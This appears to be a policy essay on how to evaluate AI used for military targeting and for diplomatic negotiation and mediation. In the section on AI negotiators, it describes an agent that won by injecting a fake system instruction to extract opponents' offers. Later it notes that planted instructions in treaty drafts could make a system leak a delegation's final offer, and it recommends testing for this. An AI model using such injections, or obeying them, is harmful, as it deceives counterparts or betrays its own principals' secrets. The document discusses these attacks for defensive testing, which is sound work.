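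Meanwhile, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the military to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. In May, the Pentagon increased the number of companies with models authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, so testers have more models to examine and less time for each.

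One of the four pillars of a presidential memorandum of 5 June was assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful. The memorandum also called for standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts. But an article in War on the Rocks notes that it did not assign assurance to a particular office or direct funding to it, and that it repeated the demand for new models within a month. The article supports faster adoption and argues that better testing would help achieve it, because commanders use only systems they trust.

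The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit how it may use their technology. The order followed a dispute with Anthropic, which did not want its models used in fully autonomous weapons and considered the models not yet reliable enough for that. Even if an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how it fights, a government that overrules a developer's judgement about reliability needs its own test results to show that the developer was wrong.

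In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, whereas people start the action under current practice. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Moving people from starting actions to monitoring them would require new tests, because people may perform differently when they have to notice and stop a bad strike than when they have to approve it first.

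British rules put more emphasis on showing that a system is ready. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI and covers systems from design to disposal. The directive sets requirements but is not evidence that any system meets them.

### Assurance cases and limits on use

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. They start with a claim, split it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. A good case also lists what would show that a claim is false.

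For a system like Maven, the main claim might be: "This version is fit to help trained staff rank fixed military sites in one named region, if an analyst has checked recent images of each site." The case could then look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises the relevant objects | Tests on images from the region in different weather | Accuracy drops sharply in dust or snow |
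| Its records are up to date | Recent images of a random sample of sites | Some sites have become schools or clinics |
| Staff catch its mistakes | Exercises with planted errors at wartime speed | Staff approve the planted errors |
| The evidence applies to the version in use | Version records and repeated tests after changes | The developer has replaced the model |

If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims, the 5% doubts could add up to 20%, which leaves at least 80% confidence that all four hold. The main claim fails if any one of them does, so averaging the four confidence levels would hide the combined doubt.

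An assurance case also shows which claims lack direct evidence. Only proxies, such as forecasting records and expert ratings, could support the claim that striking particular sites will make the enemy negotiate. A commander could still use the system to rank sites, but would not have equally strong evidence for letting it choose the campaign's aim.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends that commanders define the scope of an AI system and set the time, place and context in which staff may use it. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations, and that units recertify regularly and record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

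The reports on Minab show why a written scope matters. If Central Command staff believed that Maven would catch outdated intelligence, and Palantir did not consider that its responsibility, nobody may have been checking for it. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often understand them differently from how the contract describes them. An assurance case would have had to state whether the system was meant to find outdated records, and testers could then have checked whether the staff knew this.

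A well-organised case could also make frequent updates easier to manage. When a developer replaces a model, the audit of the targeting database may still be valid, but the recognition tests and staff exercises need repeating. Some automated tests could be finished within 30 days. Exercises with enough officers to detect a rise in missed errors would probably take longer, so a commander might limit the new model to summarising documents until those exercises were complete.

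Assurance cases can fail when people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. People could assume the same of a targeting system that has completed 13,000 strikes. Reviewers who do not answer to the programme's managers are more likely to question that assumption, provided they have enough staff and the authority to delay a system's use.

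## How can AI support for diplomatic negotiation be tested?

Peace talks are harder to evaluate than an air strike, where investigators can visit the site and see what the missiles hit. A signed agreement doesn't show whether a delegation could have obtained better terms, and neither does a failure to reach one. Much of the work behind a negotiation is easier to check, and AI systems can help with at least five parts of it.

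| Task | Example from ceasefire talks | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing positions | Listing each side's interests | Whether the documents support each entry |
| Predicting the other side | The chance that it accepts monitors this week | What it does by the end of the week |
| Drafting text | A clause on where monitors may go | Gaps, contradictions and mistranslations |
| Proposing packages | A faster withdrawal in exchange for fewer monitors | Each side's gain, if the evaluator knows what it wants |
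| Mediating | Suggesting a compromise to both delegations | Both sides' gains and satisfaction in simulated talks |

Governments have disclosed little about which of these tasks they give to AI. According to WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, foreign ministries were using AI in May 2025 for routine work such as writing speeches. The US State Department was experimenting with its own systems, and Britain was working on AI to plan negotiation scenarios. Humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with governments and armed groups for access to people in need, have been more open. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than a hundred of them tried ChatGPT in a 2024 summer programme, mainly to analyse cases and condense information.

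Professional mediators are interested in AI but wary of it. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds draw on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts to identify uses before, during and after talks, and they call for tests designed for mediation. Few tests exist for any kind of foreign-policy work. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, and found 12 relevant papers.

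### The Strategic Headwinds simulator

Anyone can try the Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator, part of CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* series. The researchers used AI to help them find 20 possible items for an agreement in published peace plans, covering territory, security, the economy and justice. Experts, some of them close to the talks, then scored each item from 0 to 10 for how well it would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and for how willing each party would be to compromise on it.

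A user builds a draft agreement by adding items. The simulator marks each party as supporting an item, opposing it or willing to negotiate, and a chart shows the party's satisfaction with the whole draft. A line on the chart marks the level below which CSIS expects a party to walk away, based on that party's best alternative to an agreement. If a party falls below the line, the simulator can highlight items that might bring it back above the line.

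AI has a smaller part in this than some descriptions suggest. WBHM reports that the researchers began by training a model on hundreds of peace treaties, but the scores come from experts. A related CSIS report, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, used commercially available models that looked up passages in 333 peace agreements and 79 news articles. One resulting settlement included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, which CSIS acknowledged might be unappealing in Ukraine. Someone who knows the present war therefore still needs to check a draft built from past treaties.

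Testing the simulator therefore mostly means testing whether experts can guess what Moscow or Kyiv would accept. CSIS describes how it built the tool but reports no such test. In November 2025, CSIS's *Will Trump’s Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* compared the survey data with the provisions of a real plan. An evaluator could also record the predicted reaction to each provision before the parties reply. The test should include packages as well as single items, because a government might refuse neutrality on its own but accept it with strong guarantees. A public refusal may be a bargaining move, so some predictions that look wrong would be correct about what a government would accept in private.

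### Scoring a simulated negotiation

In a simulated negotiation, organisers can assign each side's preferences instead of guessing them. They can record whether the sides reach a deal, how much each side gains compared with having no deal, and how much the two gain together (the joint gain). Afterwards, they can ask both sides how satisfied they are with the terms and with how the other side treated them.

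Suppose a side gives issue *k* a weight *w*ₖ, and gets its way on that issue to a degree ℓₖ between 0 and 1. Its points and its gain are

*U* = Σ *w*ₖℓₖ

gain = *U* − *B*

where *B* is what having no deal is worth to that side. The joint gain is the sum of the two sides' gains.

For example, two sides, A and B, might be negotiating the withdrawal of B's troops. A wants them out in 30 days with 200 monitors, while B wants 90 days and no monitors. A gives timing 70 points and monitoring 30, and B does the reverse. Failing to reach a deal is worth 0 points to both.

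| Agreement | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues: 60 days, 100 monitors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Trade them: 30 days, no monitors | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| A gets everything: 30 days, 200 monitors | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B gets its way on monitors and half its way on timing: 60 days, no monitors | 35 | 85 | 120 |

Each side does better by giving up the issue it cares less about than by splitting both issues, though splitting looks fair. This trade raises their combined score by 40 points, from 100 to 140, and an evaluator can score an adviser by how many of those points its users obtain. If teams without advice average a combined 110 points and teams with advice average 130, the advice has raised the share of the 40 points that teams obtain from a quarter to three-quarters.

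The other measures prevent misreadings of this score. A deal in which A gets everything has the same total as an even split, so the total has to appear next to each side's points. The number of deals can mislead too. If A's alternative to a deal were worth 60 points, the even split would leave A 10 points worse off than walking away, but it would still count as a success. The right measure also depends on whether the system is a mediator, which should care about both sides, or an adviser working for A.

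### What the points leave out

Pozniak and Sania include private preferences and domestic ratification among the features that make foreign policy hard to evaluate. The example shows how both can make the score misleading. Suppose B pretends to care greatly about a slow withdrawal, and A settles for 60 days and no monitors. The total of 120 includes half of the 40 points, but A gets 35, less than it would get by splitting everything. A test for A's adviser should therefore include opponents who bluff.

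Now suppose A's and B's parliaments must approve the deal. The even split has a 90% chance of passing both, but the trade has a 60% chance because A's voters want monitors. If rejection is worth 0, the expected value to each side is 45 points for the split and 42 for the trade. The trade is better only if its chance of passing is above 64%.

Under this trade, nobody would be in place to notice if B's troops came back, either. A simulation that ends when the agreement is signed would give this trade the highest score in the table, although it may be the agreement most likely to collapse. Stefan Heumann, a German technology-policy expert, told WBHM that people saw the 1938 Munich agreement as a step towards de-escalation, yet it led to catastrophe. Czechoslovakia lost part of its territory but had no seat at those talks, so a measure of the negotiators' joint gain would have left out its losses.

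Organisers can build some of this into the exercise by having other players vote on ratification, or by holding a second round, set a year later, in which each side decides whether to keep its promises. The results would then depend partly on the organisers' assumptions about voters and compliance, so they should vary these assumptions to see whether the ranking of advisers changes.

### When AI does the negotiating

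The best-known early result comes from Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that predicted the other players' moves, planned its own and wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

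Cicero negotiated for itself, under fixed rules and with a known way to win. Pozniak and Sania point out that real diplomacy has no such limits, since states can even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. Cicero's result shows that a program can persuade people to cooperate in a game where every player wants territory on the board, but it is weak evidence that a program can find out what a real government wants.

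A larger experiment tested which negotiation styles work for AI. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had 253 people write instructions for AI agents, all running on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations. The later journal version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how the other side felt about the negotiation and how many turns it took.

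Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more joint value. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned fewer points than cold agents. That comparison may be unfair to them, because they probably closed some difficult deals that cold agents would have lost. An evaluator who looks only at signed agreements could underrate a cautious diplomat in the same way.

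Agents sometimes scored very differently across the four measures. The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", tricked its opponents with a message that looked like a system instruction and asked them to list their offers, including their final one. Its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4% of the competition. The overall winner, which prepared systematically before each negotiation, reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top on value claimed, value created and satisfaction.

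Those satisfaction ratings came from other AI agents. People also negotiated with the agents in a separate part of the competition, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the AI ratings. A correlation of that size accounts for less than a third of the variation, so AI ratings are a poor substitute for human ratings.

Newer work also shows a conflict between gaining more from a deal and getting others to accept it. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, put people, language models and programs that reason with explicit probabilities into the same games. The probabilistic programs gained the most, but they made aggressive proposals that others often rejected. Rejection can do more harm in diplomacy, where a rejected ceasefire may mean another month of fighting, than in a game where a player can recover in the next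 round. Researchers are also cautious about what such games can predict. *TradeWar*, a benchmark for AI agents that negotiate over trade, comes with a notice that it is "not intended for real-world policy recommendation".

### When AI mediates

A mediator doesn't take sides, so the natural measures of its performance are joint gain and the satisfaction of both parties. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, mediates between people who disagree about political questions. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The members see the statement with the best combined ranking, criticise it and receive a revised version.

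More than 5,000 people took part in the study. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to slides from UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on trade law. The slides also note that the human mediators were untrained volunteers and that the task was to summarise opinions, not to settle a dispute. People can endorse a well-written statement without making the concessions a delegation makes when it signs a ceasefire, such as withdrawing troops or accepting monitors.

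*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studied a small role-played dispute between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey. The 164 human participants played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each dispute had no mediator, a human mediator from a group of 50 online recruits, or an AI mediator based on GPT-5. The sellers set their own preferences by dividing 100 points among a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology, and the researchers scored the outcome with the formula above.

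They also measured how much room for trading each dispute offered, using one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' weights. This is 0 if both sides have the same priorities. For the withdrawal example, it is

1 − (70 × 30 + 30 × 70) / (70² + 30²) = 0.28

The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. It may also have increased joint gain more where there was more room for trading, but that result was marginally significant.

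Two details of the design limit what a foreign ministry can conclude. Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' preferences, which are the hardest thing to learn in peace talks. The sellers' preferences also shifted, and those they stated before and after the dispute had an average correlation of only 0.58. Even a perfect score therefore measures success against preferences that some sellers had partly abandoned by the end.

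According to the UNCITRAL slides from March 2026, no study had yet compared AI with a trained mediator. Hale and Gratch's human mediators were also novices. A test for a ministry would need experienced mediators, and only the organisers would see the preferences.

The work before the parties meet may be easier to score. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares each party in a private conversation, and two studies that compare it with a human mediator in a conflict between roommates. If organisers assign the parties' preferences in such an exercise, they can count how many each mediator discovers. They could also have one party lie and see whether the mediator notices.

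### When AI predicts or advises

Public voting records offer a way to test predictions about real governments. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used United Nations Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. They asked models to predict how each member voted on a draft resolution and whether the Council adopted it. Most of those models now have successors. A delegation might want these predictions from an adviser, although the models did not negotiate or mediate in the test.

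Of the 17,430 votes in the data, 17,020 were in favour, so a program that always predicted "in favour" would be right 98% of the time but would never identify any other kind of vote. Liang and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each kind of vote. That program would score 33%. GPT-4o, the best of the models, scored 82% on predicting votes. It scored 68% on predicting whether the Council adopted a draft, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

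The voting score depends heavily on a few predictions because the data contain only 16 votes against. Even if all of them were in the test, predicting one more correctly would raise the balanced accuracy by about two percentage points. The models may also have read about many of these votes in training, as in the backtests described earlier. By the time of a vote, members have already revised the draft in closed consultations. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can recognise the result of those talks, while a delegation needs to know in advance which change of wording would win a vote.

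Studies with humanitarian negotiators come closer to testing advice. Ma, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, had GPT-4 fill in templates that negotiators use to prepare, such as a list of the facts and norms on which the two sides agree. They ran it 30 times on each of two real, anonymised cases. For one case, they compared the results with templates completed by practitioners and found an average similarity of 0.92 to 0.93, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The model took seconds to do work that took the practitioners a week or more.

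The researchers conclude that the templates are comparable in accuracy. But as with the crisis recommendations described earlier, similarity scores don't show whether a difference matters. A better test would include a template with a few deliberate errors, such as a wrong statement about whether a militia will let the food trucks through. If that template also scored 0.92, the measure could not distinguish a sound analysis from a dangerous one. The evaluator should also compare two practitioners' templates to learn how much experts differ.

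Tests should also measure the kind of help negotiators want from AI. Ma, Mei and colleagues worked with 32 experienced negotiators, 15 of whom compared ChatGPT with a tool designed to lay out the context, the options and their risks. The researchers found such tools more effective than direct recommendations. Negotiators tolerated occasional errors because they already check information with colleagues. A test that scores only the AI's recommended package would miss this use. However, the negotiators' preference doesn't show that they obtain better terms. An evaluator could test this by giving teams either kind of help in a simulated negotiation, with errors planted in some of the AI's summaries, and comparing the points they score.

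### Replaying past talks

Real negotiations would make more convincing tests than a dispute over a jersey. An evaluator could give a system the documents from an old negotiation up to a certain date and ask for the next proposal. That proposal would be hard to judge, however, without knowing what the parties would have agreed to. The 333 agreements that CSIS used contain what the parties signed, but a signed text seldom shows what else each side would have accepted.

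Suppose A and B had really negotiated their withdrawal and agreed on 60 days and 100 monitors. An adviser that proposed the trade would get a low score for differing from the historical agreement on both issues, although both sides would have preferred its proposal. An adviser that copied the habits of past diplomats would get a perfect score. Archives of agreements also leave out failed talks, so they cannot be used to test whether a system recognises when a delegation should walk away.

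A government's internal papers can be good evidence of what it would have accepted in a negotiation. For example, an archive may hold instructions that allowed its delegation to agree to a withdrawal in 30 days in return for having no monitors. But instructions can change during talks, and the evaluator needs the papers of both sides. Probably few negotiations are documented that well, and the famous ones are the most likely to appear in a model's training data.

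Disguising the case may reduce that problem. *SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark for AI mediators, bases its scenarios on real conflicts but gives the parties fictional names. A model may still recognise a conflict from the order of events. The benchmark's instructions also call for a history that makes the deadlock feel "natural" and "inevitable". Such a history could leave out the false leads and missed chances that real mediators face. For a replay, it would be better to keep the irrelevant cables and mistaken reports in the file.

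### Advice that stays out of the room

A ministry could avoid many of these problems by running a system alongside live talks without showing its advice to the delegation. Each evening, a separate team would give the system the same documents the delegation has and ask for forecasts, draft clauses and a proposed package. The team would seal the answers, as described earlier for one-off decisions. The delegation's staff would answer the same questions in writing, so reviewers could later compare the two sets of answers.

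A system can be tested during live talks without showing its advice to the negotiators. The advice then can't harm the talks, and the model can't have learned the outcome in training. If the system predicted that the other side would accept monitors, reviewers would know within days whether it was right. They could also check whether it noticed a road missing from the monitoring plan before the staff did, or suggested a package of terms a week before the delegation successfully proposed it.

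But parallel use doesn't show how the other side would have responded to packages the delegation never offered. If the system recommends the trade on Monday but the delegation proposes an even split, the system's advice on Tuesday is for a negotiation that the trade might have changed. Because the diplomats don't see the advice, parallel use also can't show whether they would have used it well. A laboratory study that Hale and Gratch describe has a similar limit. Human mediators whose behaviour more closely matched a language model's suggestions achieved better outcomes, but easy disputes might have produced both the closer match and the better outcomes.

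Like the forecasts about the Iran war, forecasts from one set of talks also tend to be right or wrong together. The ministry would therefore need to repeat the exercise in several negotiations, with the same version of the model if possible.

The evaluators also need a rule for emergencies. If the system identifies a clause that would leave a town without water, keeping the advice sealed would protect the trial but harm the town. Before the talks begin, the ministry should name someone outside the delegation to read the answers and decide when to pass on a warning. If that person passes one on, the reviewers would exclude the issue from the comparison or record when the trial stopped being blind.

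Confidentiality is the largest practical obstacle to testing. To get useful advice, a delegation has to tell the system how far it is willing to go, which is also what the other side would most like to find out. In interviews with 13 negotiators, Ma and colleagues heard concerns that model providers might not keep such information secret. They suggest using models that an organisation can run on its own computers. A trial would then test one of these models, which may be weaker than the commercial one the ministry was considering.

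The other side's documents remain a danger even when the model runs locally. A draft treaty could contain a hidden instruction to reveal the delegation's final offer, similar to the trick that won "Inject+Voss" its points. Before a parallel trial, testers should plant such instructions in documents to see whether the system follows them. During the trial, the system should have no way to send messages outside the team.

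Testing is harder for a mediator because both sides' secrets would go into the system. One side may agree to this and the other refuse, and a mediator who did it without asking could lose the trust of both. Trust and confidentiality were among the participants' main concerns at the workshop that Atalan and colleagues describe. A mediator could ask for permission in advance, or give the system only what both sides have said openly, though the system would then have less information than the mediator does.

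Secrecy also limits who learns from the results. Pozniak and Sania note that governments have strategic reasons to hide how they use AI and developers have commercial ones. They propose secure access for outside auditors and invented scenarios that reveal no classified facts. Once the talks are over, a ministry could publish the questions and scores from a parallel trial without the negotiating positions behind them. If the questions are too sensitive, it could let an auditor with security clearance recalculate the scores and publish only the totals, including those from trials in which the system did badly.
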